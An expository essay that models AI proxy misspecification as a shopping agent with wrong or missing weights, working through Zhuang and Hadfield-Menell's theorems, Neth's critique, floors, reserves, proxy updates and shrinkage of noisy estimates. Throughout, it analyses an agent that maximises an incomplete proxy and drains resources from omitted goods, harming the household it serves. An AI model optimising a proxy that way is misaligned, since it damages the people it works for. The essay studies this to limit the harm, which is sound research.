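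The rule never understates D when the agent under-weights a good with at most half of the total weight. Berend and Kontorovich show this for over-weighting a good with at least half, and the under-weighting case follows by the symmetry between w and 1 − w.

The final table gives the exact budget-equivalent loss, 1 − r^w / (1 − w + rw), for a range of errors. The 10% and 90% columns contain the same numbers in reverse order, and the 50% column is the same read up or down.

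| Estimated weight ÷ true weight (r) | True share 10% | True share 50% | True share 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 30.0% | 80.2% | 85.5% |
| 1/10 | 12.7% | 42.5% | 33.7% |
| 1/2 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 33.7% | 42.5% | 12.7% |
| 100 | 85.5% | 80.2% | 30.0% |

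## Forgotten goods and minimum amounts

An agent that underestimates a good's weight by a factor of 100 still buys a little of it. If the estimated weight is zero, the agent buys none, and the household's true utility contains the term c_j log 0. The logarithm tends to minus infinity as its argument approaches zero, so true utility is minus infinity, and finite gains on the other goods can't offset that. The budget-equivalent loss is 100%, however large the budget and however small the forgotten good's true weight.

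A tiny weight is far better than none. Suppose the household values ten goods equally, and the agent gets nine weights right. By the formula for a single wrong weight, the tenth has to be about 2,900 times too low before the loss reaches half the budget, and at a millionth of the true weight the loss is only 72.1% of the budget. At zero the household loses everything, however accurate the other weights are, so forgetting three goods is no worse than forgetting one.

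The loss is infinite because of the logarithm. A household that would lose only a finite amount of utility by going without a good would need a different utility function. But under any utility function, an agent that maximises an incomplete proxy has a reason to take resources away from whatever the proxy omits.

### What happens to omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this problem for a human who gives a robot an incomplete objective. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute the human cares about. True utility U and a cost function G both rise with every attribute. A state is feasible only if G is at most zero, so the human can't have unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot's proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. From a given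 starting state, the robot changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can go. It passes only through feasible states, but the model doesn't specify its route.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the robot could not have finished. In the shopping model, any money spent on a good with no proxy weight could instead buy more of a good that has some.

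This alone doesn't make the outcome a disaster, because the loss is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. As the system maximises a proxy that covers only revenue and engagement, true utility rises at first and then falls. If the proxy is the sum of those two and no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with 7.07 of each and none of the others. True utility is then 14.1, compared with 20 when all four attributes equal 5.

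For unlimited losses, their second theorem requires a compactness condition. Ignoring the minimum values, the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and give the human at least utility u must be compact for every u. A set of states is compact if it contains its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, moving the state far enough in any direction must make it infeasible or undesirable.

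Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds exactly when every incomplete proxy is arbitrarily harmful, provided the minimums are low enough. Compactness guarantees that, among the states that give the human at least u, one has the highest proxy value. Lowering an omitted attribute in that state and using the freed resources to raise a listed one pushes the proxy above that value, so the human must now get less than u. A robot that maximises the proxy will therefore leave the human with less than u, unless a minimum stops it from lowering the omitted attribute. This argument works for any u, however low.

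### The shopping model as a special case

The theory needs a utility function with a value at every point, and log-linear utility has none when an amount is zero. This problem disappears if the attributes are the logarithms of the amounts. Put s_j = log x_j, so that x_j = exp(s_j). True utility and the budget constraint become

U = Σ c_j s_j and G = Σ p_j exp(s_j) − B ≤ 0.

Both rise with every s_j, as the theory requires. As the amount bought of a good falls to zero, its s_j goes to minus infinity, so the attribute has no minimum unless something forces the agent to buy some of the good.

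Compactness follows in two steps. No good can take more than the whole budget, so s_j is at most log(B / p_j). If utility is at least u, then the term for good j must supply whatever the others can't, which gives

c_j s_j ≥ u − Σ_{i≠j} c_i log(B / p_i).

So every s_j is bounded below as well as above. The set also contains its boundary, because U and G are continuous and both constraints allow equality. The log-linear model therefore meets the condition whenever all the true weights are positive.

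Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler sufficient condition for compactness, but the shopping model fails part of it, the requirement that the cost of raising an attribute stay above some positive number. In the shopping model that cost is p_j exp(s_j), the money spent on the good, which approaches zero as the quantity of the good does. This failure doesn't matter, because the direct argument settles the question of compactness.

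The theorem doesn't show how low a minimum must be to cause serious harm. In the shopping model, the household loses half the value of its budget only when the agent cuts a good with a 10% true share to about 1/2,600 of its proper amount. Even a modest guaranteed supply of each good therefore protects a household much better than no guarantee.

### Neth's objections and his example

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for deciding when a proxy does harm, because it is too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

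It is too weak because it shows only that a proxy would be harmful if the minimums were low enough, and they might not be. In his running example, true utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the constraints are 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and x, y ≥ 0. Compactness holds, but whether maximising the proxy lowers true utility depends on where the agent starts.

This example is a log-linear shopping problem in disguise. Let X = 2^x and Y = 2^y be the amounts of two goods. The constraint becomes X + Y ≤ 20, which is a budget of 20 with both prices equal to 1. Utility becomes

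x + y = (log X + log Y) / log 2,

so the two goods have equal weights of 1/log 2, or about 1.44. Requiring x and y to be at least zero means that the household always gets at least 1 unit of each good. The proxy forgets Y, so the agent buys the minimum of Y and spends everything else on X.

| State | Units of X and Y | Neth's x and y | True utility | Equivalent well-spent budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
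| True optimum | 10 and 10 | 3.32 and 3.32 | 6.64 | 20 |
| Proxy optimum | 19 and 1 | 4.25 and 0 | 4.25 | 8.72 |
| Higher starting point | 8 and 8 | 3 and 3 | 6 | 16 |
| Lower starting point | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 8 |

The agent harms a household that starts with 8 units of each good and slightly helps one that starts with 4 of each. Forgetting Y is equivalent to losing 56.4% of the budget (last column).

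The gain in this example comes from money the household had not spent. With 4 units of each good, it has spent only 8 of its 20, and the agent spends the other 12. Maximising the proxy leads the agent to buy 19 units of one good and 1 of the other. Along with its mirror image, this is the worst way to spend exactly 20 with at least 1 unit of each good, so the agent could not have helped a household that was already spending everything.

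The result for the lower starting point also depends on the minimum. If the agent could leave the household with less than 0.83 units of Y, it would make the household worse off than it was with 4 units of each good. The compactness theorem describes this situation.

Neth also objects that compactness rules out every utility function that has a lower limit. If utility can't fall below some number, all the states that satisfy the cost constraint have at least that much utility, and this set is unbounded because the constraint doesn't limit how low an attribute can go. He replaces x + y with 1 / (1 + exp(−(x + y))), which always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness fails for the new function, even though it ranks all states as before and so leaves the true optimum, the proxy's choice and the direction of any harm unchanged.

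The Cobb-Douglas function has the same problem. It can't fall below zero, so it fails the condition, although its logarithm meets it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns unlimited losses, which a function with a lower limit can't have, so compactness is the right condition for their conclusion. But Neth objects that we usually want to know whether the proxy makes things worse, and the answer shouldn't depend on which numbers we assign to the outcomes.

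### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has some omitted attribute above its minimum. Maximising the proxy puts all the omitted attributes at their minimums, so the agent can't reach a true optimum when Minimal Balance holds.

Neth defends the condition by imagining the attributes as parties bargaining over fixed resources. A good settlement would give something to at least one of the parties absent from the talks. The comparison suits log-linear utility well because John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, which Neth cites, maximises the product of the parties' gains. For two parties, this product is a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights.

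In the shopping model, Minimal Balance holds if the household would choose more than the minimum of some forgotten good. Neth gives an example where it fails. Translated into goods, the household has a budget of 20, weights of 1 and 2, prices of 8 and 1, and a minimum of one unit of each good. Without the minimum, it would spend a third of its budget on the first good and get 0.83 units. With the minimum, it does best to buy one unit of the first good and spend the remaining 12 on the second. An agent that forgets the first good makes the same choice, so the household loses no utility.

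The Actual Balance condition holds if some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy must then leave the human worse off than doing nothing. In the running example, the best state with only 1 unit of Y has a utility of 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds for the household that starts with a utility of 6 and fails for the one that starts with 4, and maximising the proxy does in fact harm only the first. If the shopping model has no minimums, Actual Balance holds for any household that starts with some of every good.

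Both conditions still hold after a switch from the log-linear to the Cobb-Douglas scale because they depend only on how utility ranks the states, which is an advantage over compactness. However, Actual Balance assumes most of what it is meant to explain. Once we know that the proxy sends an omitted attribute to its minimum, assuming that all such states are worse than the present one is very close to assuming that the proxy does harm. Actual Balance is also better for diagnosing harm than for predicting it, because checking it requires knowing how bad it would be to run out of the omitted good, and the agent's list doesn't include that information.

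### Do these models assume the harm they find?

A common objection to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is that its assumptions guarantee harm. Utility and cost both rise with every attribute, so once all resources are in use, more of one thing always means less of another. In the published NeurIPS reviews of their paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer similarly thought that the results followed largely from the assumptions, and paraphrased the compactness theorem as something close to a tautology. The reviewer suggested using linear utility and a convex set of feasible states to make the reasoning easier to see. The shopping model has exactly this form if its attributes are defined as the logarithms of the amounts.

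The objection identifies the assumption that matters most, as a small change to the shopping model shows. Return to the household that values ten goods equally, with an agent that has forgotten the tenth. Suppose that nobody sells the tenth good separately, but a fixed amount of it comes with every unit of the first. The household then values the first good for two reasons and would like to spend 20% of its budget on it, with 10% on each of the other eight. The agent spends a ninth on each of the nine goods it knows about. The divergence is

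D = 0.2 log(0.2 × 9) + 0.8 log(0.1 × 9) = 0.033,

and the household loses 3.3% of its budget instead of all of it. Forgetting a good is a disaster only if the agent can take resources away from it.

Whether this helps with real proxies depends on how hard the goods are to separate. If a shop starts selling a slightly cheaper version of the first good without the tenth, the agent will switch to it and all the utility will be lost. An agent that can find more options is more likely to find one like this. Neth suggests that correlations between a proxy and a goal tend to disappear when someone optimises the proxy because the agent has a reason to break any link that uses up resources.

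The assumption that goods compete is true for a household with a fixed budget, since money spent on one good is not available for another, so the objection has little force against the shopping model itself. It has more force against applying the theorems to the world in general, where many valuable things come together or cost nothing. The reviewers were positive overall, but NeurIPS's summary of their reviews also listed doubts about real-world applicability among the main concerns. The theorems help work out what follows from competition for resources, but they provide no evidence about how much competition there is.

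### A floor under every listed good

Guaranteed amounts limited the damage in Neth's example, so an agent that doubts its weights could create its own guarantees. Suppose it has a list of k goods and sets aside a fraction m of the budget to divide equally among them. It divides the rest according to the proxy shares. Good j then gets

f_j = m/k + (1 − m) v_j.

This floor can't do much harm. Every f_j is at least (1 − m) v_j, and true utility rises with every budget share, so

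u(f) ≥ C Σ w_j log((1 − m) v_j) + K = ũ + C log(1 − m).

Here ũ is the true utility the agent would have reached without the floor, and K again stands for the price and budget terms. Adding C log(1 − m) to utility has the same effect as multiplying the budget by 1 − m. So whatever the true weights are, the household keeps at least a fraction 1 − m of the budget-equivalent value it would have had without the floor.

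The benefit can be far larger than this cost. With ten equally valuable goods, one of which has a proxy weight of zero, and m = 5%, the forgotten good gets 0.5% of the budget instead of 10%. Each of the others gets 0.5% plus a ninth of 95%, or 11.06%. The value that survives is

0.05^0.1 × 1.1056^0.9 = 0.811,

and the loss is 18.9% of the budget instead of total.

The table gives the loss for other floors. Its last column is for an agent that has made no mistakes, so the floor can only reduce utility. This agent is shopping for a household with a true share of 55% for one good and 5% for each of nine others.

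| Share of budget set aside (m) | One of ten equal goods forgotten | All weights right, but unequal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 44.9% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 30.7% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 18.9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 8.1% | 1.6% |

Even a floor of a thousandth of the budget saves more than half of the budget's value. Each further increase in the floor helps less, and the loss to a well-informed agent grows roughly with the square of m, as losses from small errors do near a smooth maximum. The loss is closest to m when the list is long and the household wants only one good on it. With ten listed goods, one of which has all the true weight, a 5% floor wastes 4.5% of the budget.

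The first column somewhat overstates the benefit of large floors, because the household there values all ten goods equally, so dividing the money equally moves the agent towards the right answer. But the case for having some floor doesn't depend on the household valuing the goods equally. If there is any chance that a listed good has wrongly received a weight of zero, an agent without a floor has an expected utility of minus infinity.

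### Goods that nobody listed

The floor works only for goods on the list. If the household needs soap and nobody has told the agent that soap exists, then k doesn't include soap, no part of m goes to it, and the household still ends up with none. The guarantee remains true but is worthless, because 95% of zero is zero. A longer list reduces this risk, but each new entry lowers the floor for all the others.

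One remedy is for the agent to leave part of the budget unspent. Suppose the household keeps back 5% and spends it on whatever turns out to be missing. With ten equal goods, one of them unlisted, the whole reserve goes to the unlisted good, which gets half its proper share. The other nine divide the remaining 95%. The loss is 2.0%, compared with 18.9% if the same 5% were spread evenly over all ten goods as a floor. The reserve does better because the household can spend all of it on the one shortage. This works only if the household notices what is missing and can buy it.

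Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a related solution, in which the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its starting level. Any gain on the proxy is then a gain in true utility, if the proxy values the listed attributes correctly with the others held fixed. They admit that it would be hard to stop a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

A NeurIPS reviewer also doubted that this would be desirable. If a tree is growing and its height isn't in the proxy, the robot has to keep cutting it back to the same height. The rule would prevent improvements that the robot didn't cause.

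With a budget, the idea can avoid both problems if the agent is allowed to move only the money already spent on listed goods. The agent then doesn't need to know what the rest of the money pays for, and it has no reason to interfere with anything that changes by itself. If the household was already spending 5% on the unlisted good, the loss is again 2.0%. When prices change, leaving the spending alone is also better than fixing the amount of the good, because a log-linear household wants to spend a constant share of its budget on each good. But the rule protects only what the household already buys, so it can't help with a need that is new or has never been met.

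### Changing the proxy over time

The household could also keep correcting the agent's objective instead of restricting the agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the human replace the proxy at regular intervals, choosing which attributes to include according to their sensitivity. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained from raising it slightly, divided by the cost. In the shopping model this is c_j / (B f_j), the utility from one more unit of money spent on good j.

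"Consequences of Misaligned AI" shows that repeated updates lead to the true optimum if each proxy contains the attributes to which utility is most and least sensitive, and the robot keeps all the others fixed. For instance, suppose a household values three goods equally but spends 60%, 30% and 10% of its budget on them, a loss equivalent to 21.4% of the budget. The first proxy covers only the goods with 60% and 10%. The robot divides their combined 70% equally, so the shares become 35%, 30% and 35%, and the loss falls to 0.3%. The next proxy covers the good with 30% and one of the others. The shares become 32.5%, 32.5% and 35%, and the loss falls below 0.1%.

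The reviewer who raised the tree example also objected that finding the sensitivities requires the true utility function, and that anyone who had it could give it to the robot. Neth agrees, and adds that the method needs every attribute to be measurable in principle, although people often use proxies because some attributes are not. He also considers using several proxies at once, but all of them could omit the same attribute.

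This objection is decisive if the aim is to reach the exact optimum, but weaker if the aim is only to avoid running out of something. A household that couldn't have listed all its needs in advance may still notice that it has no soap. In the log-linear model, the sensitivity of utility to a good rises without limit as the good runs out, so the worst shortages should be the easiest to spot. The household must then give soap a weight, but moderate errors in that weight reduce utility only slightly. Some needs are harder to notice, and a household may not miss insurance until the house burns down, or maintenance until the roof leaks.

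The timing of the updates matters too. When Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research on making AI systems do what people intend, covered the paper, one of its contributors found it interesting that the frequency of updates mattered even when every change was reversible. In the shopping model, it matters because a correction can't recover earlier losses. Suppose all ten equal goods start with the right share, and the agent halves its spending on an unlisted good each week, dividing what it saves among the rest. The household's loss is 2.0% in the first week, 17.1% in the fourth and 45.0% in the tenth. The household can restore the right split the following week, but only for the weeks ahead. If the agent stops buying the good at once and the household has no stock, the household goes a week without it before even the first correction.

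Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion about speed. If nothing limits how much damage the robot does to omitted attributes for each small gain on the proxy, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. They can guarantee improvement from updates alone, without freezing the omitted attributes, only by assuming that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the human intervenes. A shopping agent that cuts spending on one good only when it needs the money for another comes close to meeting the first assumption. The second depends on the household, which can limit how much of the budget the agent may move before someone checks the cupboards.

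## Average loss from noisy weights and how to allow for the noise

An agent rarely knows which of its estimates are wrong, but it may know roughly how unreliable they are. It then needs to know the average loss over the errors it might have made, and how to allow for those errors when using the estimates. Heitzig and Dima model the true weights and the errors as random, with all draws independent. The logarithm of each true weight is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance η², so the median weight is 1 and a larger η makes the goods more unequal in value. Each log error e_j is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ².

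About a third of the estimates are too high or too low by more than a factor of exp(σ), which is 1.6 at σ = 0.5, 2.7 at σ = 1 and 20 at σ = 3.

### The average loss

With Ĉ for the sum of the estimated weights, the loss is

L = C log(Ĉ / C) − Σ c_j e_j.

The last sum averages to zero because the log errors have mean zero and are independent of the true weights. So E(L) = E(C log(Ĉ / C)), where E is the average over all the random draws.

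If a normal variable has mean 0 and variance s², its exponential has mean exp(s²/2). A true weight therefore averages exp(η²/2) and an estimated weight averages exp((η² + σ²)/2). With many goods, both totals should be close to k times these averages. Their ratio is then about exp(σ²/2), and

E(L) ≈ k (σ²/2) exp(η²/2).

Heitzig and Dima derive this as an approximation and judge, by eye from simulations, that it works best for many goods and small η and σ. It is also an upper bound for any number of goods. To see this, hold the true weights fixed. Each estimate then averages c_j exp(σ²/2), so Ĉ/C averages exp(σ²/2). The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

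E(log(Ĉ / C)) ≤ log E(Ĉ / C) = σ²/2.

Multiplying by C and averaging over the true weights gives k (σ²/2) exp(η²/2) again, now as a ceiling.

### Why the loss seems to grow with k and η

Heitzig and Dima report that the expected loss grows with the number of goods and with η. Most of this growth comes from the scale of utility. The expected total weight is k exp(η²/2), and dividing the approximation by it leaves σ²/2. For ten goods, the expected total weight is 10 when η = 0 and 73.9 when η = 2, so every utility difference, including the benefit of a bigger budget, is about seven times larger when η = 2.

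What remains after removing the scale is smaller, and for η it has the opposite sign. For given true shares, the average of D is

E(D) = E(log Σ w_j exp(e_j)).

This expression is concave in the shares and doesn't change when two goods swap places, so it is largest when all the shares are equal. Unequal shares lower the average loss per unit of total weight. In the extreme case where one good has all the true weight and the agent's errors are moderate, that good gets most of the money.

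For small errors, the half-variance rule gives the size of the effect:

E(D) ≈ (σ²/2)(1 − Σ w_j²).

The factor in brackets is 0.9 for ten equally weighted goods and 0.675 for a household with 55% of its weight on one good and 5% on each of nine others. It is zero with a single good, since the agent can't divide the money wrongly, and it approaches 1 when there are many goods and none of them dominates. So adding goods increases the loss in budget terms, but only up to a limit.

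The table shows the share of its budget that an expected-utility household would give up for certain to avoid the random errors. The share is calculated from the average of D, for a household with two equally valued goods and for one with very many goods.

| σ | Two equal goods | Very many goods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 39.3% |
| 3 | 68.2% | 98.9% |

At σ = 3, "very many" goods means thousands. Half of the expected total of the estimated weights comes from goods that the agent overstates by a factor of more than exp(9), or about 8,100. Only one good in 741 has an error that large, so a list of ten goods has about a 1.3% chance of containing one. The average loss of 98.9% is therefore a poor guide to an ordinary shopping list, although the loss is still large with only two goods, at 68.2%.

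### Acting on the average weight

So far the agent has treated its estimates as if they were the truth. Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, a survey of forecasting from unknown sources, call this the plug-in approach. They regard it as a heuristic without a deep general justification, and prefer to average over the possibilities.

For log-linear utility, this averaging is simple. If the agent is unsure of the weights, the expected utility of a bundle is

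E(Σ c_j log x_j) = Σ E(c_j) log x_j.

Utility is linear in the weights, so, as Heitzig and Dima note, an agent uncertain of the weights should behave exactly like one that is certain of their averages. The relevant average is the posterior mean, which is the average weight given everything the agent has observed.

The random model gives this mean explicitly. Write y for log ĉ_j and t for a possible value of log c_j. Before seeing the estimate, the agent gives t a probability density proportional to exp(−t²/(2η²)). If t is correct, the density of the estimate is proportional to exp(−(y − t)²/(2σ²)). Multiplying the two and completing the square shows that, given y, t has a normal distribution with mean κy and variance κσ², where

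κ = η² / (η² + σ²).

The posterior mean of the weight is therefore

E(c_j | ĉ_j) = exp(κy + κσ²/2) = ĉ_j^κ × exp(κσ²/2).

The last factor is the same for every good, so it has no effect on the shares. The agent should set

f_j = ĉ_j^κ / Σ ĉ_i^κ.

Raising the estimates to a power below 1 is a form of shrinkage, because it pulls their ratios towards 1. When σ = 0, the power is 1 and the agent uses the estimates unchanged. As the noise grows, the power falls towards 0 and the agent approaches an equal split.

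In the original example, the estimates of 0.2 and 1.2 have a ratio of 1 to 6. If η and σ are both 1, then κ is one half and the agent uses the square root of that ratio, 1 to 2.45. It spends 29.0% on A and 71.0% on B, and the household, whose true shares are one third and two thirds, loses 0.4% of its budget instead of 10.9%. Shrinkage helps here because the estimates happened to exaggerate the difference between the goods. If the true ratio had been 1 to 6, using the estimates unchanged would have lost nothing and shrinkage would have lost 5.8%. The case for shrinkage is that, in this model, estimates that are far apart exaggerate the true difference more often than they understate it.

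The agent doesn't need to know the overall size of the weights. If their median were 50 instead of 1, every posterior mean would gain the same factor, which would cancel. But if, before seeing any estimates, the agent expects some goods to matter more than others, it should multiply each ĉ_j^κ by m_j^(1−κ), where m_j is the median weight it expected for good j. It then shrinks its estimates towards an ordinary household's budget rather than an equal split.

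Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, likewise recommend that decision analysts treat each value estimate as noisy and combine it with a prior estimate. Doing so may change the recommended decision.

### Averaging weights or averaging shares

Averaging weights requires a common scale, because doubling all of a household's weights changes the average but not the household's preferences. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the weights of A and B are 1 and 1 or that they are 8 and 2. The average weights are 4.5 and 1.5, so it spends 75% on A. Weights of 10 and 10 describe the same preferences as 1 and 1, but using them changes the averages to 9 and 6, and the agent spends only 60% on A.

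In the random model, the assumed distribution of the weights fixes the scale. If nothing fixes the scale, the agent can minimise the average of D instead of the average of L, which amounts to treating every possible household as having the same total weight. The best budget shares are then the averages of the possible true shares, which gives 65% on A in this example.

This is a special case of the theorem that the conditional mean minimises the expected value of any Bregman divergence, a family that includes KL divergence and squared error. *A Dimensionality Reduction Method for Finding Least Favorable Priors* (2022) credits the theorem to Banerjee and colleagues. *Markovian Continuity of the MMSE* (2025) confirms that the mean is still optimal for KL divergence when some of the possible shares are zero, as they are for households that don't want every good.

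### Estimates of zero

The power rule still gives a forgotten good zero weight, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. The random model doesn't cover this case, because a normally distributed log error never produces an estimate of exactly zero. An agent that finds a zero weight should suspect that nobody estimated it, and use the average weight it would expect without an estimate.

A different way of estimating the shares does produce zeros, and in this case averaging solves the problem. Suppose the agent learns the shares by watching requests, each of which is for soap with probability equal to soap's true share. If that share is 5%, there is a 60% chance that none of the first ten requests is for soap. An agent that takes the observed shares at face value then buys no soap, and the household loses all its utility.

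Merhav and Feder discuss the same failure in prediction, where an estimate based only on past frequencies gives zero probability to an event that has not yet occurred. Averaging over all possible probabilities, with equal density on each, gives Laplace's rule, which adds 1 to the number of occurrences and 2 to the number of trials before dividing. After ten requests without soap, the agent spends 1/12 (8.3%) of the budget on soap. The household loses 0.8% of its budget if the agent divides the rest correctly. But the agent must know that soap is a possible request, so the rule also fails for goods that nobody listed.

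### Face value, equal split and shrinkage

To compare the rules, let the agent raise its estimates to any power a. Face value is a = 1, an equal split is a = 0, and the best power is κ. Then f_j = ĉ_j^a / Σ ĉ_i^a, and

D = Σ w_j log c_j − a Σ w_j log ĉ_j + log Σ ĉ_i^a − log C.

With many goods, each term approaches a fixed value:

- Σ w_j log c_j approaches η², because goods with large weights count for more in this average, which moves it up from zero.
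- Σ w_j log ĉ_j also approaches η², since the errors average out.
- log Σ ĉ_i^a approaches log k + a²(η² + σ²)/2.
- log C approaches log k + η²/2.

Adding these up gives

D = η²/2 − aη² + a²(η² + σ²)/2.

So D is σ²/2 at face value and η²/2 for an equal split. With a = κ, it is

η²σ² / (2(η² + σ²)).

An agent therefore serves the household better with an equal split than by taking its estimates at face value whenever σ exceeds η, that is, when the noise in the estimates is larger than the differences between the goods. Later evidence on equal weights in forecasting and investing bears on how often this happens in practice.

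The table gives the budget-equivalent losses for η = 1.

| σ | Best power κ | Face value | Equal split | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 11.8% | 39.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 39.3% | 39.3% | 22.1% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 86.5% | 39.3% | 33.0% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 98.9% | 39.3% | 36.2% |

Shrinkage improves most on the better of the two simple rules when σ and η are equal. At σ = 3 it improves on an equal split by only three percentage points, because such noisy estimates contain little information. At σ = 0.5 it improves on face value by about two points. D under shrinkage is always at least half the smaller of the values under the other two rules, so an agent that chooses the better of face value and an equal split gets at most twice the lowest attainable D.

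### Misjudging the noise

To use the power rule, the agent needs to know κ. The formula for D can be rewritten to show the effect of choosing another power:

D = κσ²/2 + (η² + σ²)(a − κ)²/2.

The first term is the loss that no rule of this kind can avoid, and the second is the extra loss from using the wrong power κ. The extra loss grows with the square of the error in κ, so a small error does little harm.

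Larger mistakes about the noise matter, and underestimating it is worse than overestimating it. Suppose η = 1 and the true σ is 3, but the agent believes it is 1. The agent uses a power of 0.5 when the best is 0.1, and the loss is 71.3% of the budget. If the true σ is 1 and the agent believes it is 3, it uses a power of 0.1 when the best is 0.5. The loss is then 33.6%, compared with 22.1% for the best power. Underestimating the noise is worse because the agent then puts too much trust in estimates with larger errors.

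An agent that shrinks its estimates too little can do worse than one that ignores them and splits equally. This happens whenever a is more than twice κ. With η = 1 and a true σ of 3, the agent must believe σ is above 2 for its shrinkage to beat an equal split.

The agent should not always lean towards equality. If the noise is known to be σ = 1 but the goods are more unequal than it believes, with a true η of 3 and a believed η of 1, the agent uses a power of 0.5 when the best is 0.9. The loss is again 71.3%, this time because the agent shrinks too much.

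The agent can calculate the variance of the log estimates across goods, which is η² + σ². It then needs only σ² to find κ, which equals 1 minus the ratio of σ² to that variance. To estimate σ², the agent could ask the household for its weights twice. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two log estimates for a good has variance 2σ². Errors that recur, such as those from a misunderstood question, cancel in the difference, so the agent would underestimate σ, which is more harmful than overestimating it.

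Researchers who study Goodhart's law disagree about how reassuring Bayesian methods like this one are. *AISC team report*, written by participants in the 2023 AI Safety Camp research programme, concludes that maximising expected utility is always optimal for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility function. Its toy examples also show that wrong beliefs about the errors can bring the Goodhart problem back. The agent has then replaced one imperfect proxy, the estimated weights, with another, its estimate of how far to trust them. In the shopping model, the penalty for using the wrong power is the loss caused by this second proxy.

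### How much protection does a small probability give?

Abram Demski takes the objection further in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, asking why maximising a mixture of imperfect utility functions should be any safer than maximising one. An agent might give the true utility function some probability and still sacrifice it entirely if doing so served all the other candidates well. He argues that, on a first analysis, the true function's probability must be above one half to guarantee that the agent considers it at all.

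Stuart Armstrong replied in the comments that this holds only if utility is roughly linear in resources. If people suffer steep losses when some key variable runs out, the agent will avoid running out of it, which will limit the damage.

The log-linear model supports Armstrong here and gives the limit exactly. Suppose the agent has a list of candidate households, gives candidate h a probability p_h, and treats all the candidates as having the same total weight. It sets its budget shares to the average of the candidates' true shares. Every good then gets at least p_h times the share that candidate h would want. If candidate h turns out to be the real household,

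D ≤ log(1 / p_h),

so the household keeps at least a fraction p_h of the budget's value. A candidate with a probability of only 10% is sure of at least 10% of the value. Under linear utility it might get nothing, because the agent would spend everything on whichever good has the highest expected value for the money.

Demski's other main objection is that none of the candidates may be right. Bayesian guarantees usually assume that at least one is, and he thinks this unrealistic because the world is far more complicated than any list an agent can hold. In the shopping model, a near miss is good enough. If w is the household's true set of shares and w_h is that of candidate h, the bound becomes

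D(w‖f) ≤ D(w‖w_h) + log(1 / p_h).

The household loses at most what it would have lost if the agent had adopted candidate h, plus the allowance for that candidate's probability. This bound is useful only if some candidate includes all the goods the household needs. If every candidate omits soap, for example, the bound is infinite. Armstrong accepts the same limit in general terms in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He defends averaging over possible utility functions but says that Goodhart's problem will remain if the agent misses some of the key variables.

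### Choosing without a prior

If an agent can list the possible households but can't say how likely each one is, it can choose the budget shares that minimise the largest possible loss. Using D here avoids the problem of scale.

Suppose the true shares of two goods are either 90% and 10% or 10% and 90%. Guessing right loses nothing, and guessing wrong loses 82.8% of the budget. An equal split loses 30.8% in both cases.

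No other split has a smaller worst case. A short argument in *Universal coding, intrinsic volumes, and metric complexity* (2023) establishes this. For any split f, the worst of several losses is at least their average, and the average satisfies

(1/N) Σ D(w_h‖f) = (1/N) Σ D(w_h‖w̄) + D(w̄‖f),

where N is the number of candidates and w̄ is the average of their shares. The last term is zero only when f equals w̄. Here w̄ is the equal split, for which both losses are 0.368. Any other split has a higher average loss and therefore a higher worst loss.

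When the candidates aren't mirror images, their simple average doesn't usually minimise the worst loss. If the true shares are either 90% and 10% or 50% and 50%, the average puts 70% on the first good, and the worst loss is 11.0% of the budget. Putting 71.5% on the first good makes the loss 9.7% in either case. This split is the average of the candidates when the first has a probability of 53.8%.

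Information theorists solved the general problem while studying data compression. A code designed for one source of data produces longer messages when the data come from another source, and the average excess length, called redundancy, is the KL divergence between the sources. The designer of a code for an unknown source wants the smallest worst-case redundancy. The redundancy-capacity theorem states that

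min over f of max over h of D(w_h‖f) = max over p of min over f of Σ p_h D(w_h‖f).

On the left, the agent chooses f and then faces the worst candidate. On the right, an opponent chooses the probabilities p, and the agent sees them before choosing f. The agent's best reply to any p is the average of the candidates' shares, weighted by p, so the cautious agent acts like a Bayesian agent with the least favourable probabilities. Merhav and Feder credit Davisson with defining the two problems. They credit Gallager with first showing that the solutions are the same, and Davisson and Leon-Garcia, Ryabko and others with showing it independently later. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) uses the theorem to measure the worst-case error of a learning algorithm.

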